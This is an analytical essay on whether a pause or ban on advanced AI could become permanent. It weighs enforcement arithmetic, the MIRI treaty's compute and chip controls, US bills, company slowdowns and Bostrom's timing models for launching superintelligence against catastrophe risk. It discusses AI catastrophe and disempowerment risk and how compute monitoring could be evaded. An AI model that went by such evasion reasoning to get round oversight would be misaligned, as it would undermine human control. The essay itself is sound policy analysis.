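But a law could accept strong evidence instead of proof. Drug regulators approve medicines on strong evidence from trials, and an AI regulator could do the same if researchers developed tests they trusted. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes David Manheim, a participant who favours strict regulation. Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that a policy would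 stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant.

Barnett also thought that fear of a sudden jump at the end of a pause would prolong it. Chipmakers would keep improving their products while companies could not train larger models, so all the improvements would take effect at once when the pause ended. AI chips have lately offered about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. After ten years at that rate, the same budget would buy about 54 times as much compute. Officials who foresaw the jump might extend the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump larger.

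Regulators could also raise a limit on training in small steps, and Barnett accepted that they might lift a pause very slowly rather than extend it. A ban that also restricted chip production would leave fewer improvements ready to use when it ended.

Bostrom's comparison with a swimmer who balks at cold water describes another cause of delay, which can be put into numbers. Suppose that launching advanced AI feels like a cost of 10 on the day, because it might go wrong, and brings benefits worth 30 five years later. Suppose also that people divide any future cost or benefit by one plus the number of years until it arrives. (Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting.)

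- Ten years before the planned launch, the cost counts as 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.9, and the benefit as 30 ÷ 16, or about 1.9. People approve the plan.
- On the day itself, the cost counts as the full 10 and the benefit as 30 ÷ 6, or 5. People postpone the launch.

If they then choose a new date ten years ahead, the same thing happens again. People who discounted the future at a constant yearly rate would give the same answer both times. Bostrom calculates that a constant rate would have to be about 50 per cent a minute to explain the swimmer's hesitation.

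The mechanism is well known in individuals, but governments can partly protect themselves against it by passing a law that expires on a set date, so that extending the pause takes a new vote. This protection is imperfect, since the United States renews its ban on trials of edited embryos every year.

### How quickly a ban would wear off

A law can stay in force without stopping the technology. Barnett argued that nobody could enforce a ban on AI for more than a few decades without something like a global police state.

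Barnett first argued that countries would have an incentive to break a ban on AI. Most governments would collect more tax if no country undercut the others, yet tax havens survive because each one gains from its low taxes. A country that broke the ban could gain far more. He suggested that it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

The cost of breaking the ban would also fall. Barnett used one estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, training it to a human level would take about that many operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Nobody yet knows how to train a machine that efficiently, but the brain shows that it is physically possible.

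Barnett then imagined an international ban that raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its former level. Technical progress would cancel that increase after a time *t*, in years:

*t* = ln(11) ÷ [ln(*h*) + ln(*s*)]

Here *h* is the factor by which hardware improves each year for the same money, and *s* is the factor by which better software reduces the compute needed for the same result. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. At one halving every 2.5 years, the ban's effect disappears in about 8.6 years, because reducing a price to an eleventh takes about 3.5 halvings. He also cited an estimate that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Including that progress reduces the time to about two years.

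Both rates are now out of date. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves by 49 per cent a year, with a range of 36 to 66 per cent. One of its researchers' best guess is that software improves tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Assumptions | Hardware gain per year | Software gain per year | Time until an elevenfold price rise is gone |
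|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's rates, hardware only | 1.32 times | None | 8.6 years |
| Barnett's rates, hardware and software | 1.32 times | 2.5 times | 2 years |
| Current rate, hardware only | 1.49 times | None | 6 years |
| Current rates, slow software progress | 1.49 times | 2 times | 2.2 years |
| Current rates, best guess for software | 1.49 times | 10 times | 11 months |
| Current rates, fast software progress | 1.49 times | 50 times | 7 months |

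Other estimates of software progress fall within or close to this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three to four times a year, which would cancel the price rise in about a year and a half. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives estimates of 60 times a year by one method and 16 times by another. The higher rate would cancel the price rise in about six months.

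These times are too short for any serious ban, because they depend on research continuing as before and chips continuing to improve. A ban could prohibit the research. The recent gains in chips came mainly from new generations that manufacturers developed for enormous numbers of customers, and a ban would drive away most of those customers and could close the factories. If neither hardware nor software improved, the price rise would be permanent.

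Software progress might slow under a limit on compute even if research stayed legal, because some innovations help more when developers train larger models. The researcher at Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. A developer who could not train large models would lose much of this advantage. Other improvements come from better training data, and some of those would still work under the limit. For example, developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and in an early case the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute.

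The calculation also covers only the fall in cost back to its level before the ban. A secret project that would have cost $10 billion before the ban would then cost the same amount again, and few groups could pay for it or hide it. A small company could afford it only after several more years of progress.

Barnett's arithmetic is therefore a good argument against a ban that only makes hardware expensive. A ban that also stopped research could last much longer, but Barnett thought it would require police to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. How long a ban could last depends largely on how many people the police would have to watch.

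### What a lasting ban would have to control

Supporters of a ban think fairly few countries would need to enforce it, because advanced AI depends on equipment that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the advanced lithography machines TSMC needs. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

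Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this into a detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Yudkowsky and Soares also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website to illustrate what governments could adopt.

The MIRI treaty would start with the United States and China and then bring in other countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the main controls:

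- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring.
- Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored building.
- Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and intelligence agencies would search for existing ones.
- Governments would restrict research that made general AI more capable, made AI chips more efficient or helped people evade the rules.
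- Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes.

The treaty's upper limit on compute is low, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would permit specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis or driving. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the chip the treaty uses as its standard, would need to run continuously for roughly two to five years to reach the limit. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could hardly miss a project on that scale.

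Restricting research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it, but they argue that the other controls would fail within years without it. Suppose a dangerous system requires 10²⁷ operations today, a thousand times the limit. If software became three times as efficient each year, the rate they use, developers could build that system within the limit after a little over six years. If it became ten times as efficient each year, they could do so after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical.

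They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and classify some results, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons research since 1946. This would seriously restrict those people's freedom, but it would be far from the police state Barnett expected.

The estimate may not hold for long. More students learn the skills every year, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would have been technically sufficient in late 2025. They also warned that if an existing AI could do much of the work of improving AI, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. A treaty therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait to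 adopt it.

Alexander doubts that a ban would lead to tyranny. Treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign or because the terms don't work, and he thinks voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops and gaming computers. That makes both a police state and a permanent block less likely. Using a forecasting tool that predicted advanced AI in 2040, he found that even drastic limits on compute delayed it only to 2070.

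One example made him less confident. California has come close to banning new houses in many places, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a very capable police state. The comparison is limited because nobody can build a house in secret. But it shows that a rich democracy can block something valuable for decades through ordinary planning rules, even when many people want it.

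### Who would decide to lift it

Under the MIRI treaty, the ban would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of demonstrated success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power, and each added condition would give opponents of AI another reason to delay lifting the ban.

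In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The requirement of public support closely matches Bostrom's worry, because hostility that helped bring about the ban could also keep it in place after scientists were satisfied.

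The MIRI treaty includes a conference every three years to review its terms, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any fundamental change, so either could keep the ban in force. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but the other members could use that time to take steps to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

How easily the world could resume AI development also depends on what happens to the chips. Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing chips in monitored buildings, partly so that people could still use today's AI. They acknowledge that a country could seize its chips and try to build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would make cheating harder, but it would also make a temporary ban closer to a permanent one.

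Scher and colleagues do not promise that the treaty would last as long as necessary. Leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

### Companies that slow themselves down

Of the three kinds of pause that Bostrom compares, a pause by a leading company is the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when a rival catches up. If the danger looks serious enough, the rival may agree to wait too, but the pause becomes harder to maintain as more companies reach the same level. It would also be short, because when Bostrom wrote in 2026, any lead was only a few months and it was unclear which company was ahead.

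Company leaders have recently moved towards this idea. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the letter as asking the American government to slow development so that safety measures can catch up. Reece (2026) quotes a more cautious passage, that society "may need the option to buy time". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

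On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies had to slow the pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Evaluators could use this access to find a reason to slow down, but granting it does not itself slow development.

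The leaders were not asking for a ban, and Amodei wrote that the United States and its allies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they gave up more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them and threaten national security. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was either an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or an election-season trick. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have seen voluntary limits as the only way to avoid stricter ones.

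Whether a halt lasts depends less on AI companies' motives than on the competition between them. A company that loses money by waiting while its rivals catch up has a strong reason to resume development.

### What Washington could do

A government can keep a pause in place after companies want to end it. Bostrom thinks this risk is greater after a mass movement against AI. He presents no data for this, but the logic is plausible. An official who halts a model because it failed a test can allow it once it passes. If a politician won an election by promising that nobody would ever build superintelligence, no test result would meet the terms for lifting the ban, and the movement that supported the promise would punish a change of mind.

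The bill closest to what Bostrom fears comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It would also pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need approval to deploy those systems. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the department as Cabinet-level.

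The permanent part of the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, which would include much of what counts as advanced AI, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A later Congress could repeal it if supporters of AI had enough votes. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, it was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

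Three other proposals have attracted more attention as possible laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act with members of both parties in July 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national framework based on risk. Trahan has since revised it. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared her version with the other two that December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would slow development:

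- Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. It could stop a particular model but would probably have little effect on the general pace.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. It could become a de facto ban if the regulator set a standard that no model could meet.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It could slow the whole American industry, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

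None of the three sets out to prevent advanced AI permanently. The MONITOR Act could most plausibly do so by accident, through the strict regulation Barnett described. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing advanced AI once it meets a safety standard might in theory be better than an outright moratorium, but that regulators would struggle to define the standard precisely.

The White House has mostly resisted such measures. President Trump opposed the calls for more oversight in September, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has fought state attempts to regulate the most capable models. But his administration has shown that it can stop a model without a new law. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored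 them on 1 July. Bostrom thinks brief, specific interventions like this are less likely to become permanent, and this one restricted access to the models without banning work on their successors.

A government could also exempt its own military from a moratorium. Bostrom warns that this would move AI work into secret programmes with less public oversight. Companies might then have to stop for decades while those programmes built advanced AI that the public had even less reason to trust.

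### Agreements between rivals

An American ban would not bind China. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Berkowitz's September claim that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart is therefore no longer quite true, but a warning in a party journal is far from an offer to halt development. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

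The rivalry makes a unilateral ban fragile, but it could help preserve a ban that both countries had joined, because each would want the other to stay stopped and would watch for cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that the two together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to take part. They estimate that if the two stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

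Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide prohibition is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. Loose enforcement would create a different danger, since AI would advance in secret programmes or in the least cooperative countries. He is more favourable to a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached a dangerous stage, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

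Current international initiatives are much more modest. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A week earlier, António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. Neither proposal includes a halt. They could slow AI somewhat if they led to stricter testing. They might also lead countries to appoint inspectors and get used to cooperating, which could help with a later treaty.

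A worldwide ban would also have to survive changes of government. Suppose it began in 2028, and each American presidential election brought a 10 per cent chance that the United States would withdraw. After seven more elections, in 2056, the ban would have a 48 per cent chance of still being in force. After 25 elections, or a century, the chance would be about 7 per cent, even if China never left. On these numbers, which are invented but not extreme, a ban could quite possibly last for decades but would be unlikely to last for centuries.

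The risk of withdrawal might not stay constant. It could rise if other countries found ways around the ban or voters came to believe that AI was safe. Barnett raised the opposite possibility, that over centuries people under a stable world government might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. The ban would then become easier to keep because hardly anyone would want advanced AI.

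## What would be lost if advanced AI never came?

If advanced AI never came, people alive today would mainly lose years of life, assuming Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) tries to estimate that loss. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where the patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. The patient can reasonably ask how the operation would change their life expectancy and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe.

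The calculation uses the person-affecting view, so it counts only people who already exist. The impersonal view, on which Bostrom based much of his earlier work, gives a very different answer.

### A choice between now and never

Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years left with it. He gets the 40 years by rounding the difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30.

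The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate for ever, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). Most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, so the figure assumes that superintelligence ends ageing, but not that it reduces the other risks a healthy 20-year-old faces now.

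If *x* is the catastrophe probability, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

A table in the paper labels this cut-off "acceptable AI-risk", but in the comments on the forum version Bostrom said it could be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He said the model shows only when average life expectancy would rise, and that he included the model because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied that a much smaller risk would lower life expectancy. He also agreed that he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily.

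The cut-off is much lower if superintelligence can't stop ageing. If it adds only 20 years, giving people 60 left instead of 40, launching raises life expectancy only if the risk is below 33 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cut-off is 67 per cent, and if it is ten times as good, 93 per cent. The case for accepting a very high risk therefore depends mostly on either a cure for ageing or an enormous improvement in daily life.

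### How long to wait

In practice people could also wait while researchers made superintelligence safer. Waiting has a cost, because people keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

- *t*\* is the best wait, in years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.
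- *p*₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the probability falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10 per cent a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.

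If the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best wait of about 0.67 years, or eight months. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the expression is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.99, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

In both cases people should launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, because at that point the loss from further waiting equals the gain. At a risk of 20 per cent, safety work removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year. A year's wait carries a 2.5 per cent chance of death, but someone who dies waiting loses a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is 80 per cent likely. The expected loss is therefore about 2 points, slightly less than the gain, so a short wait is worthwhile.

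Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the best wait. If a starting risk of 50 per cent halves every year, people should wait 3.9 years, by which time the risk is about 3 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch immediately, because they would die faster than the launch became safer. The longest waits come from a very high starting risk and slow progress. For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The paper's table has 14.3 years, apparently by mistake.)

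In the model, a permanent block is the best choice only if the risk is above 97 per cent and safety work never reduces it. If the risk starts at 99 per cent but falls by even a thousandth of its current level each year, the best choice is to wait 58 years and then launch.

### What changes the answer

Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this by treating each year as worth 3 per cent less than the one before. Centuries of extra life then count for much less, while the chance of dying soon counts almost in full. He also considers that life after a successful launch might be twice as good as life now.

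Bostrom's last adjustment is for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He uses a formula from health economics in which a life twice as long is worth only about 1.67 times as much, so the coin toss is a bad bet.

| Assumptions, with risk falling 10% a year | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
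| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

As long as safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, none of these changes lengthens the wait from years to centuries. Discounting has a much larger effect when progress is slow or absent. If safety work achieves nothing, discounting lowers the risk above which people should never launch from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by a thousandth of itself each year, the best wait is 142 years. Hardly anyone alive today would see the launch, so for them such a wait would be almost the same as a permanent block.

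Bostrom's more elaborate model distinguishes between the years before anyone can build superintelligence and a pause after it exists but before its general release. He expects safety work to go fastest early in that pause, when researchers can study the system and use its help. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. During the pause, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, before progress slows again. The five years before the pause would remove less than a quarter of the risk, and the first sixteen months of the pause would remove nearly half of what remained.

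In that scenario the best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20 per cent and sixteen months if it is 50 per cent. If people could also choose how quickly to reach superintelligence, the best plan at either level of risk would be to get there at once and then pause for sixteen months. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and slowing down just before release.

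This advice depends heavily on rates of progress that Bostrom assumed rather than measured. If researchers learned little from the finished system, or could not study it safely, there would be less reason to hurry towards it. With leads of only a few months between developers, a pause of more than a year would probably also need an agreement between rivals.

People who agreed about the risk would still disagree about when to launch advanced AI. Someone old or seriously ill may not live through a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People in poverty have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should accept a somewhat earlier launch.

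### Counting people who may never be born

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and was far more willing to accept delay. If humanity survives and spreads beyond Earth, nearly everyone who ever lives will live in the future. A delay prevents only the lives that people would have lived during it, while extinction prevents all future lives.

Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Delaying advanced AI by 10 million years would lose 1% of that future, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 1% of it in expectation. The cut is therefore worth any delay shorter than 10 million years. The exact threshold depends on how long civilisation could last, but on any long estimate a delay of a few decades would lose very little by comparison.

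This argument still depends on the delay eventually ending. Suppose a fully successful future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and the best future humanity could reach without advanced AI has a value of *v*. This leaves aside for now the risk that something else destroys civilisation during a long wait.

- Launching now with a 20 per cent catastrophe probability has an expected value of 0.8.
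- Waiting a thousand years, and reducing that probability to 1 per cent, has an expected value of almost 0.99.
- Never launching has a value of *v*.

Bostrom believes all the really great futures depend on superintelligence, so for him *v* is close to 0. On that view, a permanent block is nearly as bad as extinction and worse than launching today, but waiting is much better than either. Someone who thinks humanity could achieve nine-tenths as much without advanced AI would set *v* at 0.9. That person should prefer a permanent block to an immediate launch, but still prefer a long wait followed by a safe launch to both.

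The two views therefore differ more on delay than on a permanent block, and some estimates fall between them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 analysis by Binder, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Neither view is obviously a good guide to policy on its own. Haggstrom, who dislikes the 2026 paper, had earlier been just as uneasy about Bostrom's 2013 claim, based on the impersonal view, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A government that took these arguments literally could use the 2013 claim to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, or the 2026 models to justify gambling with every future generation to extend the lives of the present one.

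### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Advanced AI could also make people much richer, and a permanent block would prevent that. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asked how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

He supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it would carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He describes the risk figures as "completely made up". People should keep using the AI as long as

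yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists often value a year of life at around $250,000, so Jones values a year of life at 6 times yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the left side is 6 per cent and the right side is 10 per cent, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

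How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, no amount of money can raise well-being above a certain level.

| Value of γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
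| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ at 2, an American's well-being is 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite wealth is 7. Infinite wealth would raise that well-being by only a sixth, so an American should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death for that gain.

The answer also changes abruptly with the yearly risk. At 2 per cent a year, the left side of the rule is 12 per cent, and people should stop at once whatever the value of γ. Nobody can tell whether the true risk is closer to 1 or 2 per cent, so Jones gives no single answer about whether to build advanced AI.

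Jones's result changes if AI also helps people live longer. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) reports that if AI halved the death rate, cautious people would accept a total risk of 25 per cent or more, up from 4 per cent. Extra money quickly loses value to someone who already has plenty, but a longer life can compensate much more directly for a risk of death. Jones and Bostrom use different models, but both find that medicine is a much stronger reason than wealth to accept a large risk.

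The wealth from advanced AI may matter more to poorer people. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that an extra thousand dollars is very valuable to someone poor and less so to someone rich. Poor countries might therefore accept more risk from AI than the rich countries where most of the leading developers are. If poor countries would have shared in the growth, they would also lose more from a permanent block.

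In Jones's simple model, the yearly risk never falls, so his advice to stop at once does not justify stopping permanently. At today's value of life, using the AI becomes worthwhile if safety work brings the yearly risk below about 1.7 per cent. Keeping a ban in place beyond that point would give up growth that people had good reason to want.

### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but most people would have no say in the launch of superintelligence. Haggstrom calls it "shockingly elitist" to discuss a gamble with everyone's life without mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent.

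In the forum comments, Bostrom answered a similar objection from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher. He said that a surgeon's patient normally makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the risks, and that people can likewise study the consequences of launching superintelligence without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand, because even a correct estimate that an operation would lengthen someone's life doesn't entitle a surgeon to perform it without permission.

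A requirement for majority consent could also block advanced AI for as long as most people opposed it, as a majority of American voters did in one poll in September 2026. Haggstrom would presumably accept that delay, since he thinks the alternative imposes a risk of death on people who have refused it. But the people who would die of old age or disease during the halt might not have agreed to the halt either.

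Haggstrom also thinks the paper allows Bostrom to argue for speed and then, when challenged, to say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that people might quote the work that way, and said the same was true of much of his writing. The paper does state that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Do people want humanity to continue?

Kulveit's main complaint was that the models leave out much of what living people want. Many want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. A person-affecting view could include all these wishes, because the people who have them already exist.

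Bostrom replied that concern for children favours launching AI later and concern for elderly parents favours launching it sooner, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end mattered, but said it belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

That omission could change the answer considerably. One commenter reran the second model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that fell by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Those people could expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the probability of catastrophe at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Even a modest concern for future people therefore turns a short pause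 into a long one, though not into a permanent block.

How much people care about the distant future is less clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, cited governments' plans for nuclear waste and climate change as evidence that people do care. He also thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current residents than on such plans, and often leave debts to their successors. Both could be right, since people may care little about improving the lives of distant generations but a great deal about whether those generations exist.

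Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned like this. They might have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view alone, but Bostrom suggests only that it may deserve some weight alongside others.

The commenter who reran the second model also noticed that the first treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, because the average person can expect the same number of years in both cases. Yet nearly everyone would be appalled by a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares about humanity's future, the 97 per cent chance of extinction is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that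 deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to proceed is not, and that the plan would produce extreme inequality. Both replies appeal to moral considerations that are missing from the model.

### Would everyone live longer?

All of Bostrom's models assume that a successful launch reduces the death rate for everyone. Critics doubted this, because the resulting treatments might be expensive, slow to spread or available only in some countries. Average life expectancy can rise even when most people don't benefit. Suppose a launch has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and only one person in a hundred gets the treatment. Average life expectancy still rises from 40 years to about 43, but the other 99 people face a 20 per cent chance of death for no benefit.

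The models also leave out futures that people might consider worse than death. Several commenters feared that a few powerful people would control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. If that is a serious possibility, someone could reject the gamble even if the chance of catastrophe were low, because surviving the launch would not guarantee a good life.

Some people may not want such a long life. Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He suspects that people hold this view mainly because old age now brings pain, loneliness and illness. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left,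 but much weaker evidence about whether they would want another thousand years or would risk everyone's life to get them.

Other research might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive at the end. He tests many rates of safety progress but gives no probability for such a medical breakthrough. When a critic raised this, Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

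How much people would lose from a permanent block depends partly on whether other medicine could extend their lives. If later years are discounted at 3 per cent and AI safety makes no progress, people with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to about 44 per cent. If other medicine gave them 200 years, the limit would fall to about 12 per cent. The loss therefore also depends on what else the block stopped. A ban like the one MIRI proposes would allow existing models and specialised medical AI, so people would lose only the treatments that neither those tools nor human researchers could find.

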